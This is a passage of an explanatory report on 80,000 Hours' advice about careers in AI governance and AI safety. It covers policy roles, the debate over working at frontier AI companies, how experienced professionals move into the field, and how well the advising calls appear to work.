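| Civil service | Knowledge of how agencies decide, and contacts | Enough about AI to take part in technical debates |
| Economics | Economic policy expertise and skill with data | Which AI policy questions matter, and how to write for policymakers |
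| Security | Information security expertise; an existing clearance | How AI companies and government institutions work |
| Engineering | The ability to read AI research and judge whether a rule is workable | How to explain it to non-experts, and often how to work politically |

80,000 Hours says that even a bachelor's degree in computer science is often highly valued in Washington. The experts it consulted particularly emphasized being a "bridge" between technical and political people. But for research jobs, 80,000 Hours calls earlier research experience the most important qualification, so an experienced official with no publications may find it harder to show they are qualified than a recent graduate with several.

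Skill can't overcome some barriers to government jobs. Most federal jobs require US citizenship, and some need a security clearance, which can take many months. Many jobs are also partisan, and a past donation to one party can rule out jobs with the other. People trying to enter a new part of Washington often have 20 to 30 informal conversations first. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job because promotion is slow, but thinks the civil service can suit people who are already fairly senior or have built relevant career capital elsewhere.

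People can test their fit for policy research without committing much time, by writing an analysis of an AI policy question, posting it on a blog and asking people whose judgement they trust for comments. If they get no encouragement or sense of progress after a month or so, 80,000 Hours advises them to stop working alone and consider a fellowship or a graduate programme, where they would have mentors.

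The main drawback of AI governance work is that people may never know whether it helped. Experts have told 80,000 Hours that much of the research may prove useless, and even when a policy passes, it is hard to trace the effect of one paper. Officials can also do harm, for instance by making AI safety look like one party's cause or by giving the impression that someone has the risks under control.

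*Building technology to drive AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes the advice to engineers. It argues that technical people who switch to policy often abandon their comparative advantage and enter a crowded field. It recommends building tools that measure AI systems instead, on the grounds that better measurement helped drive governance in climate change, food safety and COVID-19. 80,000 Hours disagrees that policy is crowded, at least for people with technical skills. But the two partly agree, because 80,000 Hours counts evaluating AI models as technical governance, and an engineer who would dislike political work can do that without becoming a congressional aide.

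### Which policy jobs will matter

In its February 2026 newsletter *Many AI policy careers won't matter*, 80,000 Hours argues that some US policy roles are much more promising than others. Much policy change happens in short "windows" when an issue suddenly gets attention, and nobody can predict when these will open. 80,000 Hours therefore advises people to build expertise and contacts early, stay flexible, and avoid long prerequisites such as PhDs if they expect the key decisions within a few years. It also advises them to choose roles that match their strengths. Technical expertise, for example, counts for more in think tanks and federal agencies than in most congressional jobs.

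The argument about PhDs depends on how long the important period lasts. Suppose a window of opportunity has a 20% chance of opening each year and only the next five years matter. Someone who is ready after one year has a 59% chance of being there for at least one window (1 − 0.8⁴). Someone who spends four years on a PhD has only the fifth year, so their chance is 20%. The PhD would have to make them about three times as influential to compensate. If the next 20 years matter, the chances are 99% and 97%, so the delay makes little difference.

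This conflicts less with Hilton's advice than it first appears to, because research leads usually need a PhD and most policy staff don't. But the same reasoning weakens another part of the newsletter. 80,000 Hours advises newcomers to put career capital ahead of specialisation and to accept entry-level jobs unrelated to AI. *The US AI policy landscape*, the longer November 2025 article on which the newsletter draws, also warns them against "tunnel vision" about AI roles. If such a job takes four years to lead to AI work, it delays them as long as the PhD would. The job is a better choice if they can switch to AI as soon as an opportunity arises, which is worth asking about before accepting.

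### Should safety-minded people work at AI companies?

Many of the jobs in both fields are at frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) concludes that "it's complicated". The organisation substantially revised the review in August 2024 because events over the previous year had made it more concerned about these companies (80,000 Hours and Arden Koehler, 2024). The 2023 version, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, had described the top companies as "reasonably inclined towards safety", which the revision changed to "at least somewhat concerned about risks".

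The case for joining an AI company is strongest for jobs aimed directly at reducing risk, such as safety research and protecting models from theft. Staff have access to better models, more computing power and more information than outsiders. 80,000 Hours also thinks these companies offer many people some of the best career capital for AI safety.

The main argument against working at a leading AI company is that most jobs there speed up the development of dangerous systems and leave everyone else less time to prepare. Even safety work can do this. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's judgements of their answers, made models easier to control but also more useful, so it arguably sped up the whole field. 80,000 Hours considers it a reasonable rule of thumb not to take work that mainly speeds up AI development. It adds that colleagues can change a person's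 views for the worse, and that high pay can make it hard to leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it.

In its 2024 analysis, 80,000 Hours suggested that work done after a model's initial training, such as fine-tuning, contributes less to speeding up AI development. This is now outdated. Much of the recent progress in coding and maths has come from reinforcement learning at that stage, so an engineer can no longer treat such work as the safer option.

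By September 2026, AFP (2026) was reporting resignations by AI company staff who warned of threats to human life. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped create modern AI, published an open letter to staff at these companies, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He concedes that people inside have far more information and resources, but argues that safety teams aren't slowing a dangerous race enough and that their work sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He rejects the argument that each company must win because its rivals would be worse. He says he spent years believing what he needed to believe to continue his own research, and asks readers to check whether they are doing the same.

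Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit trying to build safe AI, and it needs people, according to the letter. His offer also strengthens the argument, because people can more easily justify leaving when they have somewhere useful to go. Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero's work that month.

The forum post *Several promising software engineers have asked me* makes a harsher case against working at these companies. Its author doubts that one more researcher would substantially improve the odds, and points out that a contract may forbid staff to take important safety findings elsewhere. By contrast, Hilton argued in a forum reply to critics of the job board that working at these companies can be the best step for some readers, even in non-safety roles.

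Suppose a safety researcher would reduce risk by 1 unit at a nonprofit. At a company with better models and computers, the researcher would reduce it by *m* units but also add *a* units of risk by speeding up development. The company is the better choice only if *m* − *a* is greater than 1. If its resources double the researcher's output, *m* is 2, so *a* must be less than 1. The two sides disagree about the sizes of *m* and *a*, which nobody has measured. Bengio in effect thinks that *a* is large and that the companies waste much of the benefit *m*, while 80,000 Hours thinks *m* can be large enough in well-chosen safety jobs.

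80,000 Hours rejects the excuse that someone else would do a harmful job anyway, because the person a company picks is probably better at the job than the next candidate. By the same reasoning, a good safety researcher who resigns will probably be replaced by a weaker one. But Bengio is addressing many people, and a mass departure could put pressure on a company that a single resignation would not.

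His letter and the review mostly agree about jobs in product, marketing or general model development, despite Hilton's exceptions. They disagree mainly about safety jobs, where the 2024 review needs updating to reflect later events. Outsiders also question how independent such advice can be. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the effective altruism movement, in which 80,000 Hours developed, has become too close to AI companies.

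80,000 Hours tells people who join to keep reassessing whether their work is harmful and to be willing to leave. That is easier for someone who decides in advance what would make them resign and has enough savings to leave.

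## How well the advice serves people already established in a career

Much of what 80,000 Hours publishes assumes a reader with most of a career ahead of them. Established professionals with years of standing in another field have more to lose by moving into AI safety. 80,000 Hours' 2026 career review *Scaling organisations making AI go well* makes the most direct case for moving anyway.

Some philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI risks in the coming years, and most of the organisations they could fund are small. At least one nonprofit plans to grow from about 40 staff to 80 within a year. 80,000 Hours argues that these organisations need people who have managed growth before, such as someone who led operations while a staff of 30 became a staff of 100. It describes four kinds of job:

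- A chief operating officer helps to set strategy, then builds the systems that carry it out, including hiring and pay.
- A chief of staff takes work off a chief executive, for example by running a hiring round or managing some of the staff.
- A recruiting lead finds candidates, designs tests for them and refers good runners-up to other employers.
- A programme or research manager runs fellowships, events or research projects.

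80,000 Hours says a great operator can multiply the output of a whole team. Even a small effect can matter, since in an organisation of 40, someone who makes everyone else 5% more productive adds about as much as two extra colleagues.

The claim that these jobs are hard to fill comes from two surveys of employers. In the first, reported in 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025), Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes asked leading figures in AI safety about their hiring needs, and 38 people running organisations replied. They had most trouble finding great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know the field. Barnes doesn't say how many people they approached or how many named each group. The career review doesn't name the grantmaker that ran the other survey. From both surveys, 80,000 Hours concludes that the hardest posts to fill are senior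 ones in operations and management, such as chief operating officer, chief of staff and head of a large programme.

Respondents to the first survey thought one to three years of policy experience was plenty, and Barnes concluded that people don't need ten years or a niche skill to contribute. So the shortage isn't quite one of people with long careers.

Other evidence mostly agrees but is thin. *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI* covers three years of advertisements on 80,000 Hours' own job board and finds that leadership jobs most often combine management with operations, strategy or policy. But an advertisement doesn't show that the employer had trouble finding someone. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, but mainly about technical work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026),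 a review of about three years of published material, also concludes that senior operators are scarce. It bases this on unpublished data and five interviews, and finds almost no current public information about hiring in policy organisations.

### Why employers reject experienced applicants

Employers who are short of senior managers still turn away some good ones. 80,000 Hours often hears from experienced people who applied for a job that matched their background and got a vague rejection at an early stage. It says these applicants often hadn't shown enough of what hiring managers call "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety and of the organisation's aims.

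Context matters most when a manager has to make decisions on the organisation's behalf. A team that thinks humanity could go extinct within ten years will set its budget and its tolerance for bad publicity differently from an ordinary charity, so a chief operating officer who doesn't understand why will keep making the wrong calls. Employers also want colleagues who believe in the mission, and their staff are often too busy to train a newcomer. Employers ask for less context in well-defined jobs, such as building HR or IT systems. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* similarly says that organisations can typically hire finance and legal staff from outside the field, while programme and talent managers often have to come from inside it.

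Context is also hard to demonstrate from outside the field. Researchers can point to papers, but managers have less evidence of their judgement, and there are few ways to practise AI safety strategy without an AI safety job. Employers therefore rely on referrals and on people they have met at conferences, which favours candidates who have weekends free to attend. 80,000 Hours suggests writing about AI safety online, taking short consulting contracts, and applying before feeling ready. Several respondents to its survey said that a fellowship or a course from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety to newcomers, could give someone with one to three years of relevant experience enough context for work other than technical research.

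Some employers promote their own junior staff instead. One expert told 80,000 Hours they would accept a candidate with several years less management experience if that person could stand in for the organisation's leaders on strategy. Years of experience are only very weakly linked to later performance, which gives this preference some support. But 80,000 Hours offers no data showing that context predicts performance any better.

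Employers may also be mistaking familiarity with the field for understanding of it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports interviews with 18 experienced people trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. Five of the seven described screening questions that tested whether candidates had attended certain events, joined certain programmes or learned the vocabulary. A commenter with more than 20 years in public health said several people had told them that former government employees are too rigid for this work.

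### From application to introduction

80,000 Hours offers free one-on-one calls partly to help experienced people get past this barrier in hours instead of weeks. In 2019 its typical advisee was fairly early in their career and often underconfident, according to Vaidehi's *Excerpts from Michelle Hutchinsons' 80K Podcast on Advising*. 80,000 Hours now looks for people who could make a big difference soon, which often means at least five years of work experience, according to its *Talk through what's happening in AI*. Applicants don't need a background in AI, but they should want to do as much good as possible and be open to the idea that AI may advance rapidly.

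1. The applicant fills in a form, which takes about ten minutes.
2. An automated system makes a first assessment, using criteria that 80,000 Hours developed from more than 20,000 applications its staff had reviewed by hand. When it is highly confident that staff would agree, the decision may stand without a human check. Applicants can ask for a second review.
3. 80,000 Hours replies within two to three weeks. Those it accepts choose an adviser and book a video call. It often sends the others reading or suggests someone else to talk to.
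4. On the call, the adviser explains which jobs are hard to fill, tests the person's reasoning about any decision they face, and works out next steps.
5. The adviser may introduce them to hiring managers, funders or possible collaborators, and sometimes stays in touch.

Advisers hold 10 to 12 of these conversations a week. According to 80,000 Hours' *Open position*, a 2026 job advertisement, they are expected to judge on the spot what someone's comparative advantage is and which introduction or pushback is most likely to change what that person does next. 80,000 Hours made more than 1,500 introductions last year, or about one per call if it held the roughly 1,400 calls it expected to.

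Getting a call has become much harder. The ratings and the first three columns below come from the 80,000 Hours (2025) review of 2023 to mid-2025. The fourth column is calculated by division.

| Year | Applications | Calls | Calls per 100 applications | Average usefulness rating (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 909 | 284 | 31 | 5.91 |
| 2021 | 2,193 | 831 | 38 | 5.98 |
| 2022 | 5,663 | 1,423 | 25 | 5.88 |
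| 2023 | 7,949 | 1,507 | 19 | 5.91 |
| 2024 | 9,444 | 1,317 | 14 | 6.03 |

The main limit is the number of advisers. 80,000 Hours reported having four in its half-year update and aimed for roughly 300 calls in the first quarter of 2026. It also has a chatbot that anyone can use without applying.

### How many job changes do the calls cause?

The ratings show that people like the calls. 80,000 Hours' *Get free, personalised advice on your highest-impact career* also reports that 95% of those advised would recommend the service and 76% said they had changed their plans to something higher impact, but it doesn't give the survey date or the number of respondents. People who change their plans also may not change jobs. High Impact Professionals (HIP), which runs programmes for mid-career people, recently had to remove a small number of career moves from its own results because they had never happened.

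The 2025 review doesn't report how many people changed jobs because of a call, although it has such figures for other services. 80,000 Hours knew of 142 people who had found jobs or other opportunities through its job board in 2024, and of 24 placements that its 491 headhunting searches since 2023 had contributed to. It later surveyed 91 employers and credited the job board with about 181 new placements.

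The 2022 80,000 Hours user survey used a stricter test than the one behind the 76% figure. Of the 1,021 respondents who said 80,000 Hours had increased their impact, 266 had taken a different job or graduate course and thought there was at least a 30% chance that they wouldn't have done so without it. That threshold is still generous, because someone who answers exactly 30% thinks they would probably have made the move anyway. The 266 figure covers the website and podcast as well as advising.

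People who apply for a call are usually already thinking about a move, and 80,000 Hours picks the applicants it considers most promising. If 40 out of 100 advisees change jobs within a year, and 30 out of 100 similar people would have done so without a call, the calls caused 10 moves, even if all 40 people credit their adviser. Ajeya Cotra's follow-up interviews in 2018 found this kind of overstatement. In an August 2026 recruitment notice, 80,000 Hours also said that roughly half of the people eventually hired for jobs it runs searches for were never in its database.

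An advising call can be valuable even if it only makes a career move happen sooner. Michelle Hutchinson, who was the organisation's only adviser at the start of 2019, described someone at a tech company who expected to leave in a couple of years. She suggested applying to DeepMind straight away, and the person got a job there. According to Vaidehi's notes, Hutchinson also thought that most of the value comes from small adjustments to people's plans, which are much harder to count.

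A randomised trial would give a better answer. Animal Advocacy Careers ran a preregistered trial of one-hour calls similar to 80,000 Hours', but warned that practical difficulties kept the results from being conclusive. 80,000 Hours turns away most applicants, so it could choose at random among those near its cut-off and, two years later, compare the jobs of those it advised with the jobs of those it didn't. Its 2026 advertisement for advisers lists designing analyses of "whether advising is working" as a possible task for a new recruit.

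### Three months, or seventeen

Matt Beard, one of the advisers, thinks people from many backgrounds can move into AI safety within three months if they are efficient and driven. He tells them to read enough to hold a 30-minute conversation about the main problems, test their fit with small projects, publish what they make, talk to people in the field and apply for jobs. He estimates that the reading takes a couple of dozen hours. At his suggested pace of 30 minutes a day, that is about seven weeks, over half of the three months. He also says people without relevant experience may first need a year in another job.

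Beard reports that almost everyone he advised who found work in the field had followed these steps. Judging how well the steps work would also require knowing how many people followed them and did not find work.

The published cases took longer. 80,000 Hours' *How three mid-career professionals found work in AI safety* describes Renn, who had worked in communications for more than ten years, including at the UN and the Red Cross. She searched for five to six months and did contract work for an AI research lab in the meantime. Her adviser introduced her to the chief of staff at SaferAI, who encouraged her to apply for a job she had missed on the job boards. She got the job within a few weeks.

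Cameron had been a product manager in finance for ten years when they decided to change careers in August 2023. They had an advising call that month, made about 20 applications, and started as a research manager at MATS in January 2025, 17 months later. They had a second daughter around that time, and ruled out leaving London or taking temporary work. Cameron had hoped to do technical research, but learned from a course project how rusty their technical skills were. In 80,000 Hours' terms, this was a successful test of personal fit because it led them towards management.

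Nathan, who had managed $20 billion in investment funds, is now head of finance at Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally. He got the job through a general-interest form on its website. The application went quickly, but he had been planning a move since early 2023 and was taking an MBA and a master's in computer science while he searched in 2024.

None of the three clearly completed the move within three months, though Renn's last few weeks show how much an introduction can speed up the process. She is also the only one who clearly got her job through advising. 80,000 Hours chose these three cases, all of them successes, so typical searches probably take longer.

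### What happens to people who don't get in

First-hand accounts of failed moves into AI safety seem scarce, perhaps because people who give up have little reason to write about it. *15 Unconventional Ways I Used My Generalist Background* describes a former school principal's successful move. *Experience of a generalist transitioning into AI safety* is by a freelance web designer who was still trying to make one.

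The interviews in *New talent is coming to AI safety* come closest to filling the gap in evidence. The 18 people trying to move into the field had 15 years' experience on average, and most of those interviewed reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences. One went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven came to feel that they couldn't sustain the effort. One participant said "there are gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". The interviews can't be used to estimate a failure rate, because most of the 18 came forward after reading an earlier article on the subject, which may have attracted frustrated people, and because the results don't separate those who had found work from those still looking.

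Employers in these interviews disagree that few applicants are any good. One organisation had 670 applications for a single post, and one hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who looked ready to advance. By contrast, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* cites anecdotes in which hundreds apply for a generalist job and almost none are suitable. Both accounts could be true of different jobs. CVs can also mislead. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials.

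Even suitable people can fail repeatedly. If one place attracts 20 strong candidates who are equally likely to get it, each has a 5% chance. Someone who makes 20 such applications, as Cameron did, has a 64% chance of at least one offer (1 − 0.95²⁰), so more than a third of such applicants would get none. The real odds are worse for someone who has the same gap in context every time.

80,000 Hours replies that people can learn from applying, and that experienced candidates often underrate their skills. Work tests did help Cameron judge their fit. But many of those interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* got little or no feedback, and someone rejected without reasons can't tell whether to take a course, rewrite their CV or stop.

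### Whether to move at all

80,000 Hours has partly answered the complaint that it writes mainly for young people. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a shift towards filling mid-career and some senior jobs, and the newest advising page and the 2026 career review both address experienced people directly. Its general guide has changed less. The last step on its ladder of tests is an internship, a trial job or graduate study, and few 50-year-olds with a mortgage can do any of these.

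Concerns about money and status are harder to answer. 80,000 Hours concedes that people with this experience could often earn more elsewhere, and that senior staff in small organisations sometimes do administrative work. Its advisers suggest an "impact sabbatical", a few years on a lower salary before returning to the private sector. That works only if the person can return at a similar level. Anyone who resigns before finding a new job also needs savings to live on during the search. Nine months of savings would have covered Renn's search but only about half of Cameron's.

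In its general advice for experienced people, 80,000 Hours suggests trying a side project or part-time consulting instead of a full career change. But it admits that consulting contracts can be hard to find at first, and that families and existing jobs leave many people little time for side projects. People with families also have less time for employers' work tests, some of which last several days and require travel. Three people interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* said they could afford the move themselves but knew others who couldn't.

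The more basic objection is that some established professionals would do more good where they are. A senior official who leaves government gives up rank and contacts, the assets that led Todd to say established people could matter most if AI advances fast. 80,000 Hours accepts the point in principle. Its advisers promise to say so if they think someone can do more good by staying, and its sample chatbot conversation begins with what a software manager could do in their current job. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how often its advisers recommend staying.

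Whether someone with an established career should resign to look for AI safety work depends partly on what job they could return to. Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone does 5 units of good a year now, would do 12 in AI safety, and cares only about the next five years. Staying produces 25 units. If they resign, search for a year, and can return to their old job if they fail, they need about an 18% chance of success to match that. If the best job they could return to produces only 3 units a year, they need about 36%. They should therefore find out whether their employer would have them back before they resign. Searching while employed avoids most of the risk, but may take a year or more of evenings.
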